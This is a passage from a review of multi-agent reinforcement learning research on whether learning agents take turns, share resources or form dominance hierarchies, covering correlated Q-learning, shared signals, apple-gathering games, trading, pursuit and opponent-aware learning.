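The main results also average only two random seeds, so they could miss alternation even if learning often led to it. Suppose two agents with memory, A and B, settle who wins after A has won and, independently, who wins after B has won, with even odds each time. They alternate only if B wins after A and A wins after B, which has probability 1/4. In the other three cases, one agent ends up winning every episode. Two runs would then both miss alternation 56% of the time.

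The critique of the fairness ratio doesn't depend on how these learners performed. Earlier claims of turn-taking that rest on equal totals need rechecking, including Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla's claims about loss-averse learners. Rechecking them requires the order of wins with learning switched off and the score random agents would get in the same game. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that earlier studies of the Battle of the Exes did not consistently report such a baseline.

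The finding that agents fail to take turns covers only independent tabular Q-learners with a single set of learning parameters, in one family of games. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this a documented failure case and leave open whether neural networks, joint training or an explicit reward for fairness would do better.

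## Experiments in which a shared signal serves as the coin

The learners in the Honey-Jar Game could take turns only by remembering who had won. Agents that all see the same signal, such as the lamp in the game of Chicken, don't need that memory, because each agent only has to learn what to do at each value of the signal. The conclusions we can draw from such an experiment depend on who supplies the signal and on whether the agents learn their responses from their own rewards.

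### A coin inside the algorithm

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, tested learners on two grid games for two agents. In a version of these games used for teaching, the reward is −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal, and both agents receive the 100 if they arrive together. A collision gives a reward of −10 and leaves both agents where they were. Some squares have a semi-wall on one side, which lets an agent through half the time.

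Suppose two agents, A and B, start in the bottom corners of a three-by-three grid, with a semi-wall above each. The goal is in the middle of the top row, and the agents can share it. The round ends when either agent reaches it. The agents compete for the open route, which runs through the middle square of the bottom row, because only one of them can enter that square. If A takes the open route, it arrives in three moves and earns 97. B then has to try its semi-wall and arrives in time only if it gets through on the first try, so it averages 47.

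An ordinary Q-learner estimates a value for each of its own actions. Hu and Wellman's learner estimates a value for each combination of both agents' actions, and assumes that the two will play a Nash equilibrium of the game with these values as payoffs. Learning consistently converged in their first grid game, where the equilibrium values are unique, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, where the values are not unique. The example above has the same difficulty, because A always takes the open route in one equilibrium and B always takes it in another. If the agents compute different equilibria, they may both take the open route or both try their walls.

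Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005), in *Correlated Q-Learning*, use a correlated equilibrium instead, in which a device draws a combination of actions and neither agent gains by disobeying. In each state, the method works as follows:

1. It treats the current estimates Q₁(s, a, b) and Q₂(s, a, b) as the payoffs of a one-round game.
2. It finds probabilities p(a, b) that form a correlated equilibrium of that game. The conditions are linear in p, so this is a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly.
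3. It draws a combination of actions from p, and each agent carries out its part.
4. It updates both agents' estimates, using the average value of the next state under the probabilities p′ calculated there:

Qᵢ(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a, b) + α [rᵢ + γ Σ p′(a′, b′) Qᵢ(s′, a′, b′)]

Many distributions usually satisfy the conditions, so the designer also has to choose an objective. In the game of Chicken, the players' combined payoff is 4 points a round whether they follow the lamp or a rule under which A always takes the road. A method that maximises the total could therefore select either. A method that maximises the payoff of the worse-off player will select the lamp or another equal rule, but the outcome is then fair because the designer chose that objective.

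A central computation supplies the coin, using both agents' estimates to coordinate their actions. The method can therefore show that a joint plan exists, but not that independent learners would find it. Greenwald and colleagues report that it learned correlated equilibrium policies on a standard set of Markov games. They prove that certain variants converge, but only in zero-sum games and games where the agents' interests coincide. These proofs don't cover a contest in which both agents gain by sharing but disagree about who should win.

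How often the coin is tossed also matters. In the grid example, ignoring discounting, a fair coin for the open route gives each agent an expected return of 72 at the start. An agent that the coin sends to the wall expects 47. If it takes the open route anyway, the two agents collide, receive a penalty of 10 and return to the same state. With a new toss at every step, the agent then expects 72 − 10 = 62, so it prefers to collide. Under this rule, the fair coin is an equilibrium only if the penalty is at least 25. Keeping the first result until the round ends solves this problem, because a collision then leaves the agent with 47 − 10 = 37.

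### One winner for each signal value

In *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2013), agents compete for radio channels with no central computation to coordinate them. An agent that transmits alone on a channel receives a payoff of 1, one that collides receives a negative payoff, and one that stays quiet receives 0. All the agents see the same signal, which is unrelated to the channels, such as a clock or the decimal part of a share price.

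With a single channel, each agent keeps a table that says "transmit" or "stay quiet" for each signal value. Every entry starts as "transmit". In each round:

1. The agents see the signal and follow their entries for that value.
2. An agent that transmits alone keeps its entry.
3. An agent that collides changes its entry to "stay quiet" with probability p.
4. An agent that stayed quiet listens to the channel. If nobody used it, the agent changes its entry to "transmit".

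Once one agent has transmitted alone at some value of the signal, the others find the channel busy whenever that value appears and stay quiet, so the agent keeps that value permanently. With more channels, the entries also specify a channel, and a quiet agent picks one at random to listen to.

When two agents with p = 1/2 collide, there is an even chance that one backs off and the other persists. Otherwise, they both persist and collide again, or they both back off, find the channel empty and then collide again. They waste 2.5 rounds on average for each signal value.

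For N agents, one channel and one signal value, Cigler and Faltings prove that the expected time to settle is at most of the order of log N / [p(1 − p)]. The logarithm appears because each collision removes a fraction p of the remaining contenders on average. Sometimes they all back off and have to start again, but the chance of getting down to exactly one contender first is always above 1 − p. With K equally likely signal values and C channels, the bound is of the order of

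(K log K + 2K) × [C / (1 − p)] × [C + (log N) / p]

The agents settle each signal value separately, and each has the same chance, C/N, of winning it. More values therefore even out the shares, as more tosses of a coin would. To measure equality, Cigler and Faltings use the Jain index, which is 1 when all shares are equal and 1/N when one agent has everything. They calculate it from the average and the spread of an agent's share:

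J = CK / (CK + N − C)

For two agents and one channel, this becomes K/(K + 1).

| Signal values | Chance that one agent wins at every value | Jain index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.91 |
| 100 | almost none | 0.99 |

A red and green lamp is thus a poor coin for these agents. Half the time the same agent wins on both colours and so dominates, even though both agents respond to the lamp. Ten agents with one channel need more than 81 signal values to bring the index above 0.9. Cigler and Faltings got more equal shares by making agents back off more readily if they already held many signal values.

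They also tested 32 agents under imperfect conditions. With one channel, the share of successful rounds fell noticeably only when each agent misread the signal about 10% of the time. Mistakes about whether a transmission had succeeded were harmful at a rate of about 1%. In another test, agents joined one at a time after the first quarter of the group had settled. If newcomers started by transmitting at every value of the signal, the last quarter to join ended up with about 4.5 times as much as the first quarter. If newcomers started more cautiously, the last quarter got only about a fifth as much as the first. Agents of equal ability can end up with very unequal shares because of when they arrived and how they started.

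The designer wrote the rule for backing off, so the agents do not learn it from their rewards. During play, they settle only which agent wins at each value of the signal. Cigler and Faltings assume that the agents are willing to cooperate, but note that one could refuse to back off, and the others would then do better to leave the resource to it.

For comparison, they ran two general learning algorithms without a signal. These algorithms reduce regret, the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by choosing differently. In theory, the record of play under such algorithms approaches the set of correlated equilibria. With both algorithms, the agents always learned to avoid collisions eventually, but the same agents kept the channels permanently. Permanent dominance is also a correlated equilibrium, so proving that learners reach a correlated equilibrium does not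 show that they will share.

### A clock for a simulated fishery

In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021), the agents use their own rewards to learn how to respond to the shared signal. Between 2 and 64 agents fish from one stock. They can all fish at once rather than compete for a single prize, but doing so can wipe out the stock.

At each step, an agent chooses an effort ε between 0 and 1. As long as there is enough fish to go round, it catches

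εs / (2S)

where s is the current stock and S is the level at which the stock would settle if nobody fished. The catch per unit of effort is therefore higher when there are more fish. If x fish are left after the harvest, the stock grows to x·exp(1 − x/S) for the next step. An episode ends after 500 steps, or earlier if the stock collapses.

Each agent trains its own neural network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a deep reinforcement-learning method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. The network's only inputs are the agent's own last effort and reward, and the signal. In most of the experiments, the signal has as many values as there are agents. It runs through them in a fixed order, starting from a random value in each episode. Danassis and colleagues trained the agents for up to 5,000 episodes and repeated each setting eight times.

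The table shows some of the results. An abundance of 1 marks the level of S above which the stock would survive even if every agent always fished as hard as it could.

| Agents | Abundance | Steps survived, no signal | Steps survived, signal | Total catch, no signal | Total catch, signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 122 | 112 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 11 | 491 | 5 | 160 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 6 | 474 | 6 | 130 |
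| 32 | 0.7 | 71 | 500 | 34 | 197 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 22 | 67 | 62 | 80 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 53 | 500 | 101 | 1,517 |

The signal helped most when groups were large and fish were scarce, conditions in which the stock otherwise collapsed. It made little difference when fish were plentiful, and in a few settings the catch was lower with it. Danassis and colleagues report an average improvement of 258% over 44 settings with 8 to 64 agents, but four settings account for three quarters of that figure, and the median improvement is about 19%.

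The signal did not make the shares much fairer, because they were already nearly equal. The Jain fairness index was at least 0.97 in every setting, with or without the signal. In one setting, four agents without a signal all fished at every step, at about 40% of full effort on average. With the signal, two of them fished when it took its first or third value, and the other two when it took its second or fourth. Two agents with a three-valued signal took turns fishing on two of the values and let the stock recover on the third.

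These agents learned to use the signal as a timetable. Its values come in a fixed order, so the agents can take turns without remembering whose turn came last. If the values came in random order, the same responses would be a coin-flip convention, but the stock would recover less regularly.

Danassis and colleagues also found that each agent's effort depended most strongly on the signal where fish were scarce but the stock could survive. This shows that the agents used the signal, but not how much of the benefit came from all of them seeing the same one, because a private clock might also help an agent fish in bursts and rest in between. Starting each agent's signal at a different random value in every episode would separate the two effects. The result also depends on the learning method. Agents trained with DDPG, another deep reinforcement-learning method, never found a way to preserve the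 stock, with or without the signal.

### Three things called a coin flip

Researchers use "coin flip" for three different processes, and only one of them is a coin-flip convention.

| Process | Source of the randomness | What the loser does | Winners over many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on a public signal | an event that all the agents see | yields because of the signal | vary with the signal |
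| Private randomisation | each agent separately, until one gives way | yields from then on | always the same agent |
| Random tie-break | the environment, after the agents have raced | races anyway | vary by chance |

When the signal has only one value, Cigler and Faltings's algorithm is just private randomisation. Chance decides which agent wins first, and that agent then keeps winning. Averages over many training runs can hide this dominance, because each of two agents wins in about half the runs even if the same one takes every prize within a run.

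*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026), a study of contracts between unequal agents, uses the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a grid collecting coins as prizes. When there is a tie, the environment picks the winner at random.

A researcher can tell the three apart by freezing the agents' policies, putting the agents in the same position each time and changing only the signal. If the agents swap roles when the signal changes, they are using it as a coin. If the same agent goes each time, that agent dominates. If both go, the tie-break decides the winner.

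### Random events that nobody labelled as a signal

In the fishery and the radio game, the designer chose the signal and fed it to the agents. Neither experiment shows agents picking out a random event in their surroundings and using it as a coin.

Some of the people in Hawkins and Goldstone's experiment came close to using a shared signal as a coin. They followed a top-and-bottom rule, which let the random position of the better target decide who got it. Foley and colleagues' artificial learners also came close, using the roles of host and visitor, but the designers had made the role one of the few things a player could respond to.

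In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents to cross paths on a grid without a coordination signal. The agents learned a dominance convention in which one pushes ahead and the other goes around it.

Agents have trouble learning to use a random event as a coin because neither gains by responding to it until the other does too. In the Battle of the Exes with payoffs of 3 and 2, suppose that both agents can see a lamp that turns red or green at random. An agent does better to choose the worse shop on red only if its partner goes to the better one on red more than 60% of the time. Chance differences during learning could push the partner past 60%, and the two would then settle into opposite choices on red. The same could happen on green. But if they settled each colour separately, in half of cases the same agent would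 get the better shop on both colours, as in the radio game.

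## Deep reinforcement learning in grid and capture games

In most of the contests described so far, an agent only had to choose between taking and yielding. On a grid, it must also learn to walk, turn, aim and collect before it can do either. Since 2017, researchers have trained deep networks on such games, with apples, food or prey as the prize. The agents have fought, held territory, traded and formed hierarchies. They have seldom taken turns at a prize, partly because some of the games made this impossible.

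### Gathering: tagging a rival out of play

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) put two agents on a grid with apples. Collecting an apple earns a reward of 1, and a new one grows in its place after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits tag the rival, which removes it from the game for a fixed time. Tagging earns no reward, so an agent gains from it only by collecting apples while its rival is away.

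Each agent saw a coloured picture of the grid that reached 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It could step in four directions, turn left or right, fire, or stand still. The agents learned independently, using deep Q-networks, the neural-network form of Q-learning. These networks had only two hidden layers of 32 units. Training lasted 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99.

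Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often the agents fired while both were in play. The agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a tagged agent stayed out of play for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted.

An agent gains more from removing its rival when apples are scarce. Suppose one apple grows every ten steps, and either agent could collect them all. If the agents share equally, each gets five apples in 100 steps. An agent that removes its rival for those 100 steps gets ten. But if apples grow faster than the agents can pick them, removing the rival brings no extra apples and wastes the time spent aiming.

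When apples are scarce, Gathering is therefore close to the contest in which fighting does not reduce the pair's total reward. One agent alone can still collect nearly all the apples, so the pair loses little by fighting and has little to gain by sharing. Leibo and colleagues call the length of a tagged agent's absence the "cost of conflict", but the winner has the apples to itself while the loser is away. This explains why the agents fought more when absences were longer. In the contest where a fight hurts both players, more harmful fights make sharing easier to sustain.

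Leibo and colleagues also reduced Gathering to payoff tables. They took policies trained with plentiful apples as cooperators and policies trained with scarce apples as defectors, matched them against each other for whole episodes, and averaged the rewards. Most of the tables that qualified as social dilemmas were versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A peaceful agent does badly against an aggressive one because it can still be hit by the beam even if it doesn't fire. When both are aggressive, they typically tag each other in turn, and each gets some time alone with the apples.

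This resembles alternation, but neither agent yields. They compete openly, and under the game's rules the loser has to leave for a while. Leibo and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma also requires that two peaceful agents earn more than two agents that take turns exploiting each other. Helbing and colleagues expect alternation under the opposite condition, so a game in which taking turns earned the most would not have counted as a social dilemma.

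### Wolfpack and the size of the network

In Wolfpack, the second game of Leibo and colleagues, two agents called wolves chase one prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are in range. The wolves captured the prey together more often as the bonus for joint captures and the set distance grew. They either met first and hunted together, or one found the prey and waited for the other.

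The wolves need no rule about who gets the prey, because a wolf near the capture loses nothing when its partner is also nearby. The game is a useful comparison for Gathering because Leibo and colleagues varied the same properties of the agents in both.

Agents with a higher discount factor fired the tagging beam more often in Gathering and captured prey alone more often in Wolfpack. The benefit of tagging comes only later, so a more patient agent values it more. Patience supports sharing only among players that reward restraint, and these agents had not learned to do that. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience were less aggressive in Gathering and hunted together more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience improves an agent's ability to dodge the beam more than its ability to aim it.

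Agents with larger networks fired more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack, where they made more joint captures. According to Leibo and colleagues, larger networks favoured the more complex behaviour in each game, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. DeepMind's summary of the research, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, adds that the more capable agents in Gathering fired more at every level of scarcity.

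Neither Leibo and colleagues nor DeepMind say whether one or both agents in each pair had the larger network. They refer to the agents in the plural, which suggests that both did. If so, the result shows how more capable pairs behave and gives no evidence about how a capable agent treats a weaker one.

### Territory in a common pool of apples

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), up to twelve agents harvest apples in a larger field than in Gathering. The agents use the same kind of network as in Gathering, with the same eight actions and a similar view. A single hit with the beam removes an agent for 25 steps. The main difference is that apples grow back only near other apples, so overharvesting can destroy the supply.

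| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | until the next episode |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

A single agent learned to harvest without destroying its supply. Groups went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered and gathered apples inefficiently, so plenty remained. Then they became good at finding apples and stripped the field long before the episode ended. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned to tag each other, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its starting level.

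The recovery came from agents tagging each other. Tagged agents can't pick apples, so fewer agents harvest at any time and the apples have a chance to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode. The open contest thus limited harvesting somewhat, as a sharing rule would, although no agent had learned to hold back for another's benefit. Its final harvest was only slightly better than the chance baseline.

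When Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents tag, that agent established a territory. It stayed in a smaller part of the map, drove the others out and kept its apples growing. It collected more apples than the others, which depleted the rest of the field. An agent with its own territory can leave apples unpicked because it will harvest the regrowth itself. It doesn't have to rely on another agent to return the favour, as a player that yields under alternation must.

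In this experiment, the designers gave the owner its advantage. In another, all twelve agents could tag, but some maps had walls that divided the apples into four regions. Perolat and colleagues scored the equality of the agents' harvests as one minus the Gini coefficient. With twelve agents, the score is 1 if all collect the same amount and 0.08 if one collects everything. Equality was lower on maps where each region had a single entrance than on maps where regions had several entrances or there were no walls.

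The agent that first learned to keep others out of a region could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up when all four regions were equally rich, but when one was richer, the agent that held it stayed ahead. Lasting inequality can therefore arise among equal agents when one learns first and has a place that is easy to defend. Agents could also divide a field equally by holding territories, but not when there are twelve agents and only four places that are easy to defend.

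Perolat and colleagues then compared agents that tagged with agents that didn't, in groups with different numbers of each. Late in training, an agent collected more by tagging whatever the rest of the group did, so everyone tagged in the only equilibrium. The group collected most when seven of its members did not tag. Perolat and colleagues also mixed fast agents with slow ones and large networks with small ones, but they only graph those results and don't discuss them.

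### Exchange around a campfire

Agents that need two kinds of food can also share by trading. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) describes a game for four agents in which fruit grows in two corners of a grid and greens in the other two. At every step, an agent eats a tenth of a unit of each food it carries, earning a reward of 1 if it eats both and 0.1 if it eats only one. It also earns a reward for picking newly grown food.

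Day and night each last 24 steps. An agent in the dark loses up to 10 points per step, but nine squares around a campfire in the middle stay lit. A day is long enough to visit one patch, but collecting both foods means staying out after dark. The agents therefore spend the nights close together, each usually carrying only one kind of food.

The agents have no trading action. Each can move, wait, pick up food from its own square or put down half a unit of fruit or greens. It sees the seven-by-seven area around it, including which agents are there and what they carry. Each of the four agents has its own network with a memory and trains with PPO, the method used in the simulated fishery.

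The agents soon learned to forage by day and return to the fire. They then went about 45,000 training iterations without trading. Exchange began in small amounts and became regular only after thousands more iterations. In four of the five main trials, the agents split into two pairs, with one partner carrying fruit and the other greens. A trade went as follows:

1. The partners stood on neighbouring squares, and each put down half a unit of food.
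2. They swapped squares.
3. Each picked up what the other had left, and both went back to their places.

Half a unit of food lasts five steps. Eating it alongside the other food earns 5 points over those steps instead of 0.5, so each trade is worth about 4.5 points to each partner. The pairs exchanged about 1.5 units of each food per night, which Garbus and Pollack consider close to the practical limit.

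Standing on the same square would be simpler, but it would let a partner grab the food and give nothing back. Garbus and Pollack tested this by taking control of one agent and making it cheat. Every partner took its offer back in time. The agents were less careful with outsiders, who stole food from seven of the eight pairs. The agents had also learned habits with particular partners more than a general rule about trade. Each traded reliably with its usual partner, but with another agent it sometimes traded normally and sometimes not at all.

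In the fifth trial, one agent collected both foods and had little reason to trade. Two others shared a fruit patch, and the fourth had a patch of greens to itself. Before trading with one of the fruit gatherers, the fourth agent put down some greens for the other, which went to collect them and left the pair alone. When Garbus and Pollack stopped the fourth agent from leaving greens, the excluded gatherer got in the way of the trade and picked up food meant for another agent.

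Garbus and Pollack compare this with tolerated theft, in which an animal lets others take some of its food because it would lose more by defending the food than by sharing it. The same behaviour appeared in three of ten further trials in which one food was more plentiful. The excluded agent got a share because it could disrupt the trade. As in the bargaining solution for unequal players, an agent's share can reflect the harm it could do.

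To see whether the campfire mattered, Garbus and Pollack varied the penalty for being in the dark, with five trials at each level. With a maximum penalty of 3 instead of 10, the agents stayed out longer to gather both foods and traded less. With no penalty, agents sometimes dropped food they didn't need, but other agents rarely gave anything in return, even after ten days of training.

Garbus and Pollack conclude that exchange emerges only if agents spend long periods together. This is plausible, since a rare accidental gift is more likely to lead to a return gift if the two agents stay side by side. In Fruit Market, an earlier game that they describe, agents could also drop and pick up food but learned to stop giving it away. But the penalty both gathers the agents and makes it less rewarding to collect both foods alone, and their trials cannot separate these effects. A game with difficult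 ground between the patches and no reason to gather would test the second effect by itself.

### Hierarchies among agents that know each other

*Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) uses a game that has no map. Six agents form random pairs, and each pair plays one round of Chicken. Each agent sees only its opponent's identity, then plays hawk (take) or dove (yield).

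| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| **Hawk** | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

Each agent has its own network, trains with PPO and plays only against members of its own population. Rachum and colleagues say that one agent dominates another if it plays hawk against that opponent more often than the opponent does in return, and the two frequencies differ by more than 0.55.

The agents in 300 trained populations settled into stable relationships in which one of each pair played hawk and the other dove. The populations produced 248 different hierarchies, only 17 of which contained a cycle, where A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

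This is far more orderly than chance. Six agents make 15 pairs, so if a separate coin toss decided which agent ranked higher in each pair, there would be 32,768 equally likely hierarchies. Only 720 of these, about 2%, are straight rankings from top to bottom. A likely reason is that each agent has a single network for all its opponents, so an agent that learns to be bold against one becomes somewhat bolder against the others.

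Which agent came out on top appears to have been arbitrary. If about 283 populations each picked one of the 720 possible rankings at random, they would produce about 234 different rankings, and Rachum and colleagues found 231. The agents began as equals, so a high rank reflected early luck rather than strength. In a straight ranking, the top agent averages 5 per round and the bottom agent −2. If each pair took turns or flipped a coin instead, all six would average 1.5.

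But the agents could not have taken turns, because each round was a separate episode, they saw nothing of earlier rounds, and they had no shared signal. Dominance was the only convention they could follow to avoid collisions. The experiment shows that learners can find a dominance convention and agree on an order, but not that they prefer it to alternation.

They also needed to recognise each other. As Rachum and colleagues replaced the opponent's identity with a random one more often, the difference in aggression within pairs shrank. A subordinate that tried hawk usually got −10 instead of −2, because the dominant agent was already playing hawk. This enforced the hierarchy without the dominant agent having to decide to punish the challenger. The collision left the dominant agent 15 points worse off, nearly twice the challenger's loss of 8.

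Rachum and colleagues tested whether a hierarchy could outlast its members by putting some trained agents into a population of untrained ones. With two trained agents among six, the four newcomers reproduced about 80% of the relationships among the agents they replaced, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The newcomers can learn much of this order from how the trained agents treat them. If a trained agent ranks between two newcomers, it yields to one and plays hawk against the other. The first newcomer becomes bolder and the second more cautious, and they may carry this over into their own contests. In a straight ranking, at least one of K trained agents falls between two given newcomers with probability K/(K + 2). If the newcomers otherwise settle their relationship by chance, they reproduce

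(K + 1) / (K + 2)

of the old relationships on average, which is 75% for two trained agents. That is close to the result of Rachum and colleagues.

Rachum and colleagues also compared their agents' hierarchies with those of hens and mice. In both mice and simulated agents, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle. However, the researchers chose the learning rate to make the match as close as possible, so it is weak evidence that the two kinds of hierarchy form in the same way. In preliminary trials with higher learning rates, the agents adapted faster and held a rank only for a while before moving to another.

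### Who makes the capture in a team

A similar question about roles arises in capture games. Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, trained three pursuers to catch an evader that follows a fixed rule for steering away from them. Each pursuer sees everyone's position and heading, and chooses a new heading at every step. The reward is 50 for a capture, with a penalty of 0.1 for every step without one. During 125,000 training episodes, the pursuers' speed fell gradually from 1.2 to 0.4, while the evader's stayed at 1.0.

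When all three pursuers received the reward for any capture, they continued to catch the evader even at half its speed. One pursuer made most of the captures while the other two drove the evader towards it, and they did better this way than by all chasing at once. Which pursuer made most of the captures varied with the training. Because all three got the same reward, the supporting pursuers lost nothing by this division of roles and had no incentive to take a turn at capturing, although the division looks like dominance in a record of captures.

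Captures also became unequal at speeds between 0.9 and 0.6 when each pursuer was rewarded only for its own captures. As captures became rarer, only one pursuer continued to get any reward. The others had started with equal ability, but with no success to learn from, they gradually lost the ability to chase. One pursuer dominated because the others could no longer compete, not because they had learned to yield.

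Grupen and colleagues then made the team with a shared reward split captures equally by giving all three pursuers the same network weights. If two pursuers swap positions, they also swap actions, so who makes the capture depends on the pursuers' positions, not their identities. With random starting positions, each makes about a third of the captures. The equal split was not emergent, because the designers imposed this symmetry.

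Equal shares reduced captures more when the pursuers were slower. With identical weights, the capture rate fell sharply once the pursuers' speed dropped below 0.9, whereas with separate networks it fell only at much lower speeds. Grupen and colleagues then tried a milder method, which lets the networks differ but penalises each pursuer for acting differently from its teammates. With this method, equal shares barely reduced captures at speeds of 0.8 and above. Below 0.8, the pursuers needed fixed roles to catch the evader at all, and stronger penalties reduced the number of captures.

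All three pursuers had the same speed in every test, so these results concern the whole team's skill relative to its task, not differences between its members. Part of the loss in performance may also come from the method, because both versions push the pursuers towards the same heading in the same situation. A rule that made whichever pursuer was best placed the capturer would keep the roles and still spread the captures over many episodes.

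Grupen and colleagues score fairness by comparing the distribution of captures among agents with an equal split. Like the fairness ratio, this score ignores the order of captures. At very low speeds, unequal teams also appear fair because nobody captures anything.

### What favours turns over territory, trade or rank

| Game | What could settle the contest | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | positions and the beam | open contest when apples were scarce |
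| Common pool | positions, walls and the beam | open contest, and territory where exclusion was easy |
| Trading game | partners, two foods and nights together | exchange in pairs, sometimes with food for a third agent |
| Repeated Chicken | the opponent's identity | dominance |
| Pursuit with joint pay | positions | fixed roles with equal pay |
| Pursuit with individual pay | positions | most captures by one agent at some speeds |

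None of these studies reports agents taking turns at a prize by yielding to one another. However, none of them applies an alternation score, and total apple counts would not show whether agents took turns at a single tree. Researchers could test this directly by training agents in a version of Gathering with a single apple site and no beam, then recording which agent takes each apple.

Lack of patience doesn't explain why agents don't take turns in the apple games. Many apples grow within one episode, so a later apple can make up for one that a learner gave up. If an apple grows every ten steps, a discount factor of 0.99 per step amounts to 0.90 from one apple to the next, well above the 1/3 that alternation required in the costly contest.

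Space is a better explanation. An agent stays near the place where it last fed, so its position serves as a memory. Two agents can each take the nearest apple without knowing who had the last one, and each does well whether or not the other reciprocates. Alternation requires an agent to leave an apple within reach because of an earlier event that may no longer be visible. Walls strengthen territory further by making a region easy to defend. Movement can also support dominance, as in Reddi and Vinnicombe's experiment.

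Exchange requires two goods that are worth more together, and each agent must get something back quickly. In the trading game, what an agent got in return was already on the ground when it left its own food behind, whereas an agent that takes turns has to wait for the next round.

Turn-taking did appear in Clean Up, a game where apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. Everyone would rather pick apples while someone else cleans. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that groups of people succeeded when they could recognise each other and track reputations, and failed when they were anonymous. The same was true of groups of artificial agents. Both people and agents solved the problem by taking turns, although other solutions were available.

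An earlier study of the same game, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), counts a turn each time a group member enters the river to clean. Groups with higher turn-taking scores also earned more, among both people and artificial agents. When the agents could identify each other, they were less territorial in the river and took turns more.

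In repeated Chicken, recognition led to dominance rather than turn-taking. The Clean Up agents could observe each other's behaviour over a whole episode, while the Chicken players saw only a name before a single choice. The Clean Up agents were also built to care about reputation as well as the apples they collected, so their turn-taking is only partly emergent.

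## How much the designer has to supply before agents share

Researchers have added several things to plain independent learning, including a concern for reputation (as in Clean Up), a model of how the other agent learns, and enforceable contracts. With each addition, it becomes less obvious that the agents learned the resulting convention from their own rewards.

Most of the tests use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and success there does not show that agents could take turns over one prize. In every version whose payoffs appear below, players would earn less by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating, so they have no reason to alternate.

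### A model of how the other agent learns

An independent learner adjusts its policy as if the other agent's policy were fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, replaced this assumption with a forecast. Their agent, known as LOLA, expects the other agent to take one small step towards a higher return, and adjusts its own policy so that this step will benefit it. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the agents' expected returns. Agent 1 changes its parameters by

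δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, δ is agent 1's step size, and η is the step size it expects of the other agent. A plain learner uses only the term δ∇₁V₁. In the added term, ∇₂V₁ measures how agent 1's return depends on the other's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy changes the direction in which the other learns.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Each policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Remembering one round is enough to alternate, but players who took turns exploiting each other would average −1.5, which is worse than the −1 they would get by always cooperating.

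Over 50 training runs, plain learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 per round. LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other agent's last move. Their policies matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for plain learners. The 21% probably doesn't reflect reciprocity, because two agents that always defect match tit-for-tat in one of the five situations, when both have just defected. When LOLA agents had to estimate the terms of the formula from sampled games, their match with tit-for-tat fell to 66%.

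Neither the reward nor the formula includes reciprocity, so the tit-for-tat is emergent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected results in machine learning, reports that it surprised the researchers. But the designers gave each agent a great deal of information, including the other agent's payoffs and policy parameters, which independent learners don't have.

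Foerster and colleagues also used the Coin Game, which comes closer to a contest over one prize. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid with a single coin, which is red or blue at random. The agent that picks up the coin gets 1 point, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Agents that take every coin they can reach average 0 points per coin, while agents that take only their own colour average half a point each.

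Taking only coins of one's own colour works like a coin-flip convention, with each coin's random colour as the signal, but the designers built the meaning of the colours into the payoffs. The game can't show whether agents would learn to take turns, because agents that did so without regard to colour would still average a payoff of 0.

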